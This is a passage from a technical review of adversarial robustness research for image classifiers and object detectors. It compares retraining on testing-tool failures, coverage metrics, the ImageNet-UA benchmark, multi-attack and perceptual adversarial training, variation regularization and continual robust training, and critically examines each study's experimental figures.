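RobOT did better than ADAPT with fewer images, about 13,700 on average compared with 17,900. Much of its lead comes from Fashion-MNIST, and on the other three datasets its lead averages 8.6 points. Both tools helped least on CIFAR-10, which has the most varied pictures. The retraining seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. When the team retrained networks on FGSM and PGD images, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points on SVHN and by less than 0.3 points on the other datasets.

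The average gain of 51 points is probably weak evidence that the retrained networks would withstand a determined attacker. Wang, Chen and colleagues formally define robustness as accuracy under an attack on the network being measured, which would mean attacking each retrained network afresh, but in describing the experiment they mention one set of 20,000 attacked images for each dataset. If they used the same images before and after retraining, a new attack might undo the gain, as it did in Thakur and colleagues' DeepFool experiment. The CIFAR-10 test was also mild, since its FGSM attack moved each colour value by about 2.6/255, a third of the usual amount.

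The same experiments also tested networks retrained on FGSM and PGD images on failures from DeepXplore, ADAPT and DLFuzz. Accuracy was 18.6, 23.1 and 26.4 points lower, respectively, than on new FGSM and PGD images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks classified only 14% to 19% of the tools' images correctly, averaged over the selection rules. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that attack images alone are not diverse enough for retraining.

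### Searching again in every epoch

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Gao, Saha and colleagues, describes Sensei, which uses a fuzzer's methods but does not keep a fixed set of failures. Sensei is designed for natural variation, such as a tilted camera or changed lighting, rather than malicious attacks. Its search does not follow gradients, because the loss has many separate peaks as an image rotates and shifts, and a gradient easily leads to a minor one.

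Sensei instead uses a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. For each training image, it keeps a small group of transformations, such as "rotate by 20 degrees and shift by one pixel". In every epoch, it makes new ones by changing a single setting at random or by combining two existing transformations. It trains the network on the transformed image with the highest loss and starts the next epoch from the transformations that produced the highest losses. This is a form of adversarial training that uses rotations and shifts rather than small pixel changes.

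The experiments tested 15 networks on five datasets. An image counted towards robust accuracy only if the network correctly classified every transformed version of it in the test. "Worst of ten" is an earlier method that tries ten random transformations in each epoch and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Robust accuracy, three kinds of transformation | Robust accuracy, six kinds |
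|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random transformation per epoch | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | 79.9% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from training on transformed images. A systematic search adds 4.6 points to the worst-of-ten result with three kinds of transformation and 6.6 points with six. Accuracy on clean images rose on four of the datasets and fell by about three points on Fashion-MNIST.

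Gao and colleagues also compared Sensei with the usual loop of training, testing and retraining. They trained a network in the ordinary way, generated as many transformed images as Sensei would, kept the most damaging version of each training image and retrained for five epochs. Robust accuracy was lower than Sensei's on every dataset, by about 10 to 12 percentage points on four of them and by 27 points on CIFAR-10 (43.7% compared with 70.7%). On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks also had lower robust accuracy than those trained on one random transformation per epoch, which averaged 57.4%.

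This is direct evidence that recomputing the failures helps, but Sensei trained on altered images almost from the start, while the other networks had only five epochs to learn from theirs. Longer retraining might have narrowed the gap. The tests also used the same kinds of transformation as the training, so they don't show whether Sensei helps with fog or small pixel changes, for example.

### Coverage and robustness

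Coverage-guided tools rest on an assumption from ordinary software testing that exercising more of a system leads to a better one. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined this with 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, attacked each with FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA (which changes only the few pixels that matter most), and retrained a separate copy on the successful images from each attack.

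They measured robustness in two ways that did not require an attack. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer, and the Lipschitz constant limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. They compared these with eight measures of coverage using Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of networks. It is 1 if the network with higher coverage is always the more robust one, −1 if it never is, and around 0 if there is no pattern.

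Before looking at the effect of retraining, they found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (between −0.16 and −0.29), so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. They then tested whether attack images that raised coverage more led to larger gains in robustness after retraining. They found no such correlation for any coverage measure, and for one measure on CIFAR-10 the correlation was negative.

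The measures of robustness are rough estimates, and some correlations reversed between network designs. A correlation across different networks can also hide an effect within each one. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem with a controlled comparison. They used DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool that applies random changes such as noise, rotation and blur. From the failures it found, they made one set of images that raised coverage and another that did not, and retrained networks on each.

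They compared the retrained networks on 11 measures, including the share of adversarial examples misclassified and the size of the changes needed to cause errors. None of the differences was statistically significant. The p-values, which give the chance of differences at least this large if coverage had no effect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but only a noticeable one would justify the extra computation.

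Sensei provides the best evidence that neuron coverage can guide a useful search. When Gao and colleagues selected its transformations by coverage instead of loss, robust accuracy averaged 79.2% over the five datasets, compared with 80.1% with loss. Coverage may work because strongly transformed images tend both to activate unusual neurons and to cause errors. But using coverage increased training time by 50% and gave no better results than using the loss, which training computes anyway.

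### Selection rules and random choice

*Guiding the retraining of convolutional neural networks against adversarial inputs* (Durán et al., 2023) tested whether five scores choose better images for retraining than random choice does: neuron coverage, two versions of surprise adequacy, DeepGini and softmax entropy. The study used five datasets, including German traffic signs and photographs of landscapes and buildings from Intel.

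The researchers attacked a small part of the training data with FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They then used each rule to rank the original and attacked images together. They retrained networks on the top-ranked images, trying 20 amounts, and reported the best result. Half the test images were clean and half were altered by the same three attacks. The table gives the results for retraining that started from the original network's weights.

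| Dataset | Before retraining | Random choice | Neuron coverage | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 84.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 96.1% |
| Intel photographs | 68.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.7% | 64.1% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
| MNIST | 97.7% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.4% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 90.9% |

They repeated the comparison with networks retrained from scratch and with networks retrained only on attacked images. In all 15 comparisons, the best and worst rules were at most 2.4 points apart. DeepGini or softmax entropy gave the best result in 11 of the 15, but usually by a small margin. Random choice gave the best result on CIFAR-10 when the networks were retrained only on attacked images. Ranking the CIFAR-10 images took 25 seconds with DeepGini and almost seven hours with neuron coverage.

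The differences between the rules are small partly because the largest of the 20 amounts was the whole set of images, where every rule selects the same data. The rules differ more clearly in how many images they needed. For traffic signs, softmax entropy reached its best result with 12,250 of the 35,287 images, while random choice needed 29,750. Durán and colleagues picked the best amount by accuracy on the test set itself, so all the reported figures are probably a little too high.

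In 2024, Wang, Wei and colleagues compared choosing failures by their new score, contextual confidence, with choosing them at random from the same pool. To compute the score, they make copies of a failing image with small random changes and average the probabilities that the network gives to the original wrong label. If three copies give 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, the score is 0.57. A high score means that the failure belongs to a region of similar failures, so correcting it may also correct its neighbours.

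Their tool, CLOVER, searches for failures with high scores by reusing changes that have already worked. If one change made the network mistake a cat for a dog, CLOVER tries it on other cats. Retraining on images chosen by contextual confidence improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than random choice did. It beat RobOT's even sampling by about the same margin, 12% to 18%, so choosing by RobOT's score worked no better than random choice. It beat DeepGini by 40% to 45%, which implies that DeepGini did worse than random choice.

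DeepGini did poorly here but well in the experiments of Durán and colleagues, which used a different kind of image pool. Durán and colleagues ranked a mixture that included many images the network already classified correctly, and uncertainty helps to find the difficult ones. In the CLOVER experiment, every candidate was a known failure, and Wang, Wei and colleagues note that a score designed to predict errors has no clear use in that case.

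Rahman and Eisty (2025), in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, developed a method for networks whose internal workings the tester cannot see. They train a small network to imitate the one under test, then make many copies of the imitation with slightly damaged weights. If many of the damaged copies give an attacked image a different label, the image is probably close to a decision boundary, and the method selects it. They tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images attacked with FGSM and JSMA.

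They report that the method consistently beats other ways of finding failures and guides retraining well, but their figures on finding failures are less favourable. On average over the 24 combinations they tested, the images it selected included 91.1% of the failures that a selection of that size could contain. Random choice found 89.0%, and a simple rule based on the network's highest class probability found 92.4%. Random choice did so well because the selections were very large. The networks misclassified only 25% to 42% of the attacked images, so a random selection must take in about 89% of all the images to include 89% of the failures.

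The method's ranking of the images was also about as informative as a random order. Rahman and Eisty measured it with a score that averages 0.5 for a random order and is higher when failures come early. Their method scored between 0.494 and 0.505 in every combination. Surprise adequacy found only 61% of the possible failures, but these covered a wider range of mistakes, such as a 7 taken for a 1 as well as a 3 taken for an 8. A developer who wants varied training data might therefore prefer it.

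### Failures that adversarial training did not repair

Yang and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training fixes the failures that DeepHunter, a coverage-guided tool, finds. They trained networks against FGSM and PGD, with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10. These networks were significantly less accurate on DeepHunter's images than the original networks were (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not fix the failures that FGSM and PGD found either.

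Yang and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because DeepHunter rotates and blurs images, which FGSM and PGD cannot do. They ran a version of DeepHunter restricted to changes in contrast, brightness, noise and individual pixels. Adversarial training gave no more protection against these images than against rotated and blurred ones, so the gap doesn't depend only on the type of change. It may also depend on how the tool searches, or on the size of the change, since a general shift in brightness can easily exceed the pixel budget used in training.

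Part of the drop may simply reflect lower overall accuracy, since a network that recognises fewer ordinary photographs will probably recognise fewer rotated ones too. The retrained networks were less accurate on clean images (p = 0.002), and the budget of 16/255 was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

CLOVER's results suggest that adversarial training removes failures that resemble the attacks used in training. CLOVER generated 3.6 times as many failures as RobOT, which follows gradients much as PGD does, on ordinary networks and 9.2 times as many on adversarially trained ones. Its lead over ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool, hardly changed, at 2.5 times on ordinary networks and 2.1 times on adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training therefore reduced RobOT's ability to find failures far more than ADAPT's.

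### How the studies tested retrained networks

An adaptive test would run the attack again on the retrained network, and a fair comparison would include a network given standard adversarial training. The table shows how closely each study followed these two practices.

| Study | Test after retraining | Attack recomputed? | Adversarial training as a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Accuracy on validation data | No attack | No |
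| Wang, Chen and colleagues (RobOT) | FGSM and PGD images | Probably not | No |
| Gao and colleagues (Sensei) | Every transformation in the test, on each image | In effect, yes | Only the worst-of-ten version |
| Dong, Liu and colleagues | CLEVER score and Lipschitz constant | No attack, but both recalculated | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Images from DeepHunter, FGSM and PGD | Not stated | Yes, with FGSM and PGD |
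| Durán and colleagues | Clean images and images from the same three attacks | No | No |
| Wang, Wei and colleagues (CLOVER) | The same adversarial images before and after | No | Not in the main comparisons |
| Rahman and Eisty | FGSM and JSMA images made against the original networks | No, for the results on finding failures | No |

Sensei's test counts as recomputed because it tries every transformation on the finished network, so it still catches a failure that has moved from one angle of rotation to another. The entry for Yang and colleagues is uncertain because they used a standard software library for adversarial training but describe the process as adding generated images to the training data. The library may or may not have made new images at every step.

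The large gains from RobOT and CLOVER therefore show that retraining helps with new images altered in a familiar way, but not that it works better than adversarial training or would stop an attacker who can examine the retrained network. Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training alone could replace their whole loop for improving robustness, with the testing tool then checking the result.

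### Invalid and wrongly labelled inputs

Copying the seed image's label to the altered image works only if the alteration has not changed what the picture shows. If a tool turns a handwritten 6 upside down, it becomes a 9, and retraining on it with the label "6" teaches the network a mistake.

Gao and colleagues reduce the risk by limiting each kind of change. Sensei rotates an image by at most 30 degrees, shifts it by at most 10% of its size, and always starts from the original image so that small changes cannot add up. They left out brightness and contrast changes for a dataset of faces because face images are very sensitive to colour.

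DeepXplore uses several networks, so it can take the label that most of them predict. That label is wrong if most of the networks make the same mistake, which is plausible because Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another.

A perturbation budget does not guarantee a valid image either. Dong, Liu and colleagues used FGSM budgets of up to 0.4 on MNIST, where black is 0 and white is 1. That budget lets an attack darken a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten the black background to 0.4, leaving a fifth of the original contrast. With a budget of 0.5, an attack could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. Rahman and Eisty warn that even people may be unable to classify attacked images near a decision boundary. They adjusted their attacks by hand to keep the networks' accuracy on the altered images above 40%.

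Selecting images by high loss can make the labeling problem worse. If an alteration makes a plate look like an apple, a good network will classify it as an apple, and its loss will be high for the label "plate" copied from the original image. This image will then be selected ahead of valid ones. Selecting by neuron coverage has a similar weakness. According to Durán and colleagues, Harel-Canada and others found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage produced less natural images and exposed fewer defects.

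Wrong labels in the training set can create new weaknesses of the kind Sanyal and colleagues described, and those in the test set can make correct answers count as errors, as with some of the invalid images in the test behind the CIFAR-10 record. A developer who uses one of these tools should therefore have people label a random sample of the selected images without seeing the copied labels, then discard or relabel all images made by the kinds of change on which they disagree.

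## Experiments with attacks absent from training

Most of the experiments with testing tools measured accuracy on the same kinds of change used to create the training images. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to these changes. For example, Kang and colleagues describe online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

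These tests measure the change to an image in two ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single colour value, and is usually limited to 8/255. The L2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, so an L2 limit allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.

### From familiar attacks to new ones

The easiest test uses new images made by running the training attack against the original model. Thakur and colleagues' retrained classifier passed this test but failed when they reran the attack against it.

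A harder test keeps the budget the same but uses a stronger attack algorithm. Kang and colleagues tried this on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training. With a budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, its accuracy was 15.3% under ordinary PGD, 0.8% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and zero when they added a second such version. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. All three attacks were allowed the same changes to each image, so DINOv2's 15.3% reflected the weakness of ordinary PGD, not real robustness.

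Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 47.47% at that budget and 28.09% at a larger budget of 12/255.

A new attack family is usually the hardest test, but it can be easier to withstand than a stronger version of a familiar attack. The same network's accuracy fell to 4.38% when the attacker could also warp the image by shifting its pixels slightly. A recolouring attack, which replaces each colour with a similar one throughout the image, caused no errors beyond those the training attack already caused.

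Papers disagree about what counts as "unseen" or "unforeseen". Kang and colleagues require that the developer has not trained on any of the test attacks. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal require that the attacker can make every change allowed in training and some others, so a larger perturbation budget qualifies. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) uses "unseen" for the training attack run again on the retrained model. That attack is adaptive but not unseen in the sense used here.

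### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test networks on attack families that developers seldom train against. It has 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and none is limited by the usual distance between the original and altered pixels. Each attack is a formula that turns an image x and a list of settings δ into an altered image:

x′ = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the Snow attack, for example, δ controls the intensity of each snowflake. PGD adjusts these settings to raise the loss, and the budget ε limits the settings instead of the pixels. Other attacks overlay wood-like rings or coloured polygons, make blocks of the image coarser, or alter the image in JPEG's compressed form.

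The main score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Developers can use the other eleven to tune a defence. They may not train on the eight test attacks, and they must let the attacker compute gradients through the model.

People can still recognise most of the attacked pictures. Paid participants who chose from a list of labels correctly classified 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. They did worst on Glitch, which shifts the colours in horizontal bars, classifying 80.2% of these pictures correctly and marking 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the errors that networks make under Glitch may therefore not be real failures.

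Accuracy depends heavily on whether the attack settings are random or optimized to cause errors. With random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 55.2% of images correctly, and one trained against L2 attacks classified 43.2% correctly. With optimized settings, the figures were 1.6% and 13.9%. Adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on images with random snow or polygons but raised it when the snow or polygons were optimized.

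The table compares several networks on ImageNet. The L∞ column gives accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255.

| Network and training | Clean | L∞ attack | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
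| ConvNeXt-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base, L∞ training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Accuracy against standard L∞ attacks only partly predicts accuracy against unseen attacks. The two tend to rise together among adversarially trained networks, but this pattern does not hold across all networks. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no L∞ robustness, yet its score on the unseen attacks is nearly twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against L∞ attacks. Its size helps, since a version with about a seventh as many weights scored only 9.8%.

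DINOv2's first place is doubtful. DINOv2 leads the adversarially trained ViT-base by less than two points, and the eight unseen attacks also use ordinary PGD, which overestimated DINOv2's L∞ accuracy by 15 points. A better optimizer might lower its score on these attacks too.

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L∞ training because it scores 3.9 points higher on the same ResNet-50. Their per-attack results show that the whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack, where the L2-trained network gets 39.7% accuracy and the L∞-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. Both score below 1% against the coloured polygons.

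Kang and colleagues found another problem with measuring only L∞ robustness when they used an earlier version of the benchmark, with six unseen attacks on 100 ImageNet classes. The benchmark scores a network's accuracy relative to that of networks trained against the attack being tested. A score near 100 means the network does about as well as they do. As the researchers raised the L∞ training budget to 4/255, the scores for L∞ and unseen attacks rose together. From 8/255 upwards, the L∞ score continued to rise while the score for unseen attacks fell, so a developer who measured only L∞ robustness would have kept increasing the budget.

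### Training on several families at once

The obvious way to make a model robust to more kinds of attack is to train it against several. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two methods for this in 2019. AVG applies every attack to each image and averages the losses, while MAX trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss. If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, AVG minimizes their mean, 0.9, and MAX minimizes the largest, 2.0.

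They also proved that robustness to one family can conflict with robustness to another. In a simplified version of their construction, the first number in an input is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. Another 10,000 numbers are mostly noise, but they average +0.1 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative one.

One attacker may change every number by up to 0.2. This is enough to reverse the 10,000 weak clues but not the strong one, so a classifier that uses only the first number is safe from this attack. Another attacker may change the numbers by a total of at most 2. This can reverse the strong clue but hardly affects the average of the weak ones, so a classifier that uses only the weak clues is safe from this attack.

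No classifier is robust to both attackers. When the first attacker alters a positive input, its first number is still +1 and the others now average −0.1. When the second attacker alters a negative input, the result looks the same. If these two kinds of altered input are equally common, any classifier is wrong on at least half of them. As with the strip example behind TRADES, this proves that a conflict can exist but doesn't show that photographs contain one. But Tramèr and Boneh also found that networks trained on several attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone.

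Later experiments on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used L2, L∞, warping and recolouring attacks. A network fine-tuned with MAX on all four had 37.77% accuracy under the L∞ attack, compared with about 51% for one trained only on L∞ attacks.

They also trained networks on all four attacks from the start and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. MAX reached 37.44% after 61 hours of training, and AVG reached 30.39% after 52 hours. Training on one randomly chosen attack per batch reached 30.76% in 13 hours, so AVG's extra computation did not improve accuracy.

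All four attacks were in the training data, so those figures don't measure robustness to unseen attack families. On the earlier ImageNet benchmark, where the test attacks were new, Kang and colleagues found that training on L2 attacks raised the score from 14.0 to 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ attacks together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Training on L∞ and warping attacks together also worked poorly, and never gave as much robustness to warping as training on warping alone.

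Meta Noise Generation, a more flexible method, trains a second network to produce varied perturbations under several measures of pixel distance. Kang and colleagues report that it averaged 51.1% accuracy on the eight unseen attacks in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 88.9% compared with 86.5%.

### Perceptual adversarial training

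A developer can try to cover every change that people would barely notice, instead of listing families of attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced this method, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), in 2021. It measures distance with LPIPS, which feeds the original and altered images to an image classifier and compares the network's internal values. A slight warp can change many pixels a lot while leaving these values much the same, so a single limit on LPIPS distance can include small warps, colour shifts and pixel noise.

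Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal report results for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with PAT, which did not use the warping attack in training. Raising the LPIPS budget from 0.5 to 1 increased accuracy under warping from 5.8% to 64.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 71.6% and accuracy under L∞ attacks from 38.8% to 28.7%.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out that the LPIPS budget already contains a large part of what the test attacks can do. If so, much of the gain comes from covering those attacks during training, which is useful to a developer but is not evidence of transfer to attacks outside the training budget. PAT also failed to make the network robust within that budget. The network trained with a budget of 1 was only 9.8% accurate under the strongest LPIPS-based attack at half that budget, so the attacks used in training must have missed many of the worst images.

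ImageNet-UA is a stricter test because its snow, polygon and wood-ring attacks are often plainly visible. On a 100-class subset, PAT averaged 26.2%. Kang and colleagues describe this as an improvement on a baseline of 22.6%, but an L2-trained network in their full table scored 25.0%, only 1.2 points below PAT.

### Variation regularization

Another approach keeps the training attack and changes what the network learns from it. Variation regularization penalizes a network if two altered versions of the same image produce very different internal values. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal define the variation of a network's features h under a set of allowed changes N as

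V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

Here N(x) contains every version of the image x that the attacker may produce, and E is the average over the data. Let S be the changes allowed in training and T a larger set that includes S. The bound on the gap between the two losses is

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the network's output can change with its features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The reasoning is short. The worst image in S and the worst image in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the variation under T, and their losses can differ only in proportion.

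The developer cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing the new attack, so the bound is useful only if low variation under the training attack guarantees low variation under the new one. This holds for the two-weight classifier with weights (2, −1). With a budget of 0.3 per number, an attacker can move the score by 0.9 in either direction, so the variation is 1.8. If the new attack doubles the budget, the variation doubles to 3.6, so training that lowers the variation under the original budget must also lower it under the doubled one.

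Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove that such a link exists between pixel-distance attacks when the features are linear and no direction is compressed too much relative to the others. They have no proof for deep networks, but they measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 and found roughly proportional limits, though only between L∞ and L2 attacks. They did not include warping in that measurement, so the theory gives little reason to expect the gains against it.

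The training loss is the usual adversarial loss plus the largest difference found between two attacked copies of an image. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In every row except the first, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the training attack.

| Test | L∞ training | With the penalty | L2 training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 82.83% | 72.91% | 88.49% | 85.21% |
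| Training attack | 47.47% | 48.84% | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| L∞ at 12/255 | 28.09% | 33.69% | 6.44% | 13.43% |
| L2 at twice the L2 training budget | 24.94% | 24.38% | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| Warping | 4.38% | 18.62% | 0.76% | 34.40% |
| Worst of all the attacks | 2.48% | 12.59% | 0.33% | 11.77% |

With the penalty, the L∞-trained network loses ten points of clean accuracy, but the L2-trained network loses only three and gains far more against warping. Neither reaches 13% accuracy when the attacker can choose among all the attacks. Combining the penalty with PAT raised accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. On the ImageNet-UA subset, the combination averaged 29.5%, compared with 26.2% for PAT alone.

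### Adding new attacks after deployment

Developers can still train a network on an unforeseen attack once someone discovers it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues call this continual robust training. They first train a network on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears. They use adversarial training at every stage, computing fresh attacks on the current network instead of reusing a fixed adversarial set.

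Their regularizer adds the following quantity to the loss, averaged over the training images:

λ · max over x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

In this formula, h is the network's final scores before it turns them into probabilities, x′ is an attacked version of the image x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty resembles the stability term in TRADES but measures straight-line distance between scores. A theorem similar to the one for variation supports the penalty. It states that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances each attack can move the scores, plus a small sampling error. This version does not require one attack to include the other, so it also applies when a warp replaces pixel noise.

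The attacks came in the order L2, warping, L∞ and recolouring. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned at each stage on only the newest attack. "Worst of four" counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four attacks, including those it has not yet trained on.

| Newest attack | Warping, no penalty | Warping, with penalty | Worst of four, no penalty | Worst of four, with penalty |
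|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 2.08% | 48.23% | 1.24% | 31.27% |
| Warping | 54.50% | 61.50% | 5.87% | 21.14% |
| L∞ | 11.17% | 47.33% | 7.74% | 36.62% |
| Recolouring | 3.93% | 25.77% | 2.49% | 19.20% |

Without the penalty, the network became robust to warping, then lost nearly all of that robustness within two further stages. Training on warping also reduced accuracy under the L2 attack from 69.70% to 45.45%, and under the L∞ attack, which had not yet been used in training, from 28.41% to 6.09%. With the penalty, accuracy fell less, from 69.84% to 62.22% under L2 and from 34.00% to 21.40% under L∞. Adding an attack family to training can therefore reduce robustness to families not yet included.

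Forgetting is less severe if the developer keeps training on old attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues picked one known attack for each batch, favoring those that caused more errors. After all four stages, worst-of-four accuracy was 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it. MAX fine-tuning did slightly better, at 36.02%, but its last stage took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4. The staged method with the penalty took 27 hours in total, less than half as long as MAX training from the start. But on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training on all the attacks from the start gave better results.

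During initial training, the penalty can use random noise instead of an attack. For a network trained on L∞ attacks, penalizing changes in the scores under strong random noise raised accuracy under warping from 6.34% to 42.25%, but lowered accuracy under the L∞ attack from 50.98% to 40.59%. During later fine-tuning, random noise lowered accuracy on the worst of the old and new attacks for many pairs.

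### Patches for traffic signs and object detectors

Two recent studies tested networks on both the attacks used in training and new ones. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) developed a way to repair existing vision systems and tried it on traffic sign classifiers. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on images from one attack. An adapter has 99.7% fewer adjustable weights than the nearest comparable network they retrained directly. The table shows results for one of their two networks, a vision transformer.

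| Adapter trained on | PGD | AutoAttack | Square patch | Round patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 75.14% | 73.65% | 89.14% | 94.33% |
| PGD | 98.38% | 96.95% | 93.93% | 97.48% |
| Square patch | 75.84% | 75.38% | 98.45% | 98.72% |

Two of AutoAttack's four methods are versions of PGD, so the near-perfect transfer from PGD to AutoAttack is not transfer to a new family of attacks. Square and round patches also differ only in shape, which leaves transfer between patches and pixel changes as the test of a new family. Training on square patches raised accuracy under PGD by only 0.7 points, while training on PGD images removed a little under half of the errors that square patches caused. The second network, a Swin transformer, showed more transfer, with accuracy under PGD rising from 89.01% to 95.48% after training on square patches. Its clean accuracy also rose, so part of the gain may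 come from the extra training itself.

The high figures are also open to doubt because Neddo and colleagues made the training images against the original network and do not report making new test images against the repaired one. It is also unusual for an ordinary network to have 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, since ordinary ImageNet networks score zero at 4/255. The attacks were probably weak, or traffic signs are much easier to defend than other photographs.

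Averaging five separately trained adapters lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy to 59.30%, but training the five in sequence gave at least 98% accuracy under every attack, in both orders tested. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, by contrast, measured forgetting when they used recomputed attacks. If the traffic-sign tests used fixed images, they could not have shown whether the same attack would succeed with a perturbation in a different direction.

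Lee, Na and colleagues studied patches that hide objects from YOLOv5, a network that finds and names objects in a picture. Their method makes each patch from a changing random sample of images. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the usual method took 49 hours to make one. The new patches also produced a wider spread of internal values in the network, which the researchers took as a sign that the patches covered more of its weaknesses. They then retrained the network on 50 such patches, with half the training images left clean, and reran their attack.

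| Patch in the test | Objects missed before retraining | Objects missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| The training patches | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches made against the retrained network | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Before retraining, a computed patch hid 62.1% of the objects, only about ten percentage points more than random noise did, so most of the misses came from covering part of the picture. Retraining made the network better at handling such covering. However, a newly computed patch still hid 58.8% of the objects, 41 points more than noise. Lee, Na and colleagues regard this fall of 3.3 points as a significant improvement in the network's inherent robustness, but it is small, and the attack was not from a new family.

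### Diversity, strength or quantity

The CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA is the closest thing to a common benchmark for comparing ways to improve transfer. All the figures in the table come from Kang and colleagues, and the last column is average accuracy on the eight unseen attacks.

| Change to L∞ adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack: budget raised from 4/255 to 8/255 | 89.3% to 84.3% | 37.3% to 41.4% |
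| More varied images: PixMix added at 4/255 | 89.3% to 91.4% | 37.3% to 45.1% |
| More varied attacks: Meta Noise Generation instead of 8/255 | 86.5% to 88.9% | 39.8% to 51.1% |
| More images: 50 million generated ones at 4/255 | 89.3% to 92.4% | 37.3% to 51.5% |

PixMix blends training images with intricate pictures such as fractals. On its own, without adversarial training, it reached only 15.0%.

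The strength of the training attacks is the weakest predictor of robustness to unseen attacks. Increasing it brought the smallest gain and was the only change that lowered clean accuracy. In the earlier ImageNet tests, too large a budget made transfer worse. Using more images brought the largest gain, but only with a thousand times more images and fresh attacks on all of them. Without adversarial training, more images helped much less. Kang and colleagues found that training on about a billion images raised the earlier benchmark's score from 13.4 to 19.0, while AugMix, which mixes random alterations of ordinary training images, raised it from 13.2 to 23.2.

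Diversity helped nearly as much as quantity and required far less data, so it is the most promising of the three factors for a developer with a limited collection of failures. The comparison is rough, because the training recipes differ and no experiment varied the three factors separately. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of diversity. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training helped very little, as did training on 50 varied patches from one method when the network faced a new patch from that method. Results for individual attacks suggest that transfer depends largely on how closely the new attack resembles those used in training. For example, training on square patches protected a network from round patches but hardly at all from PGD.

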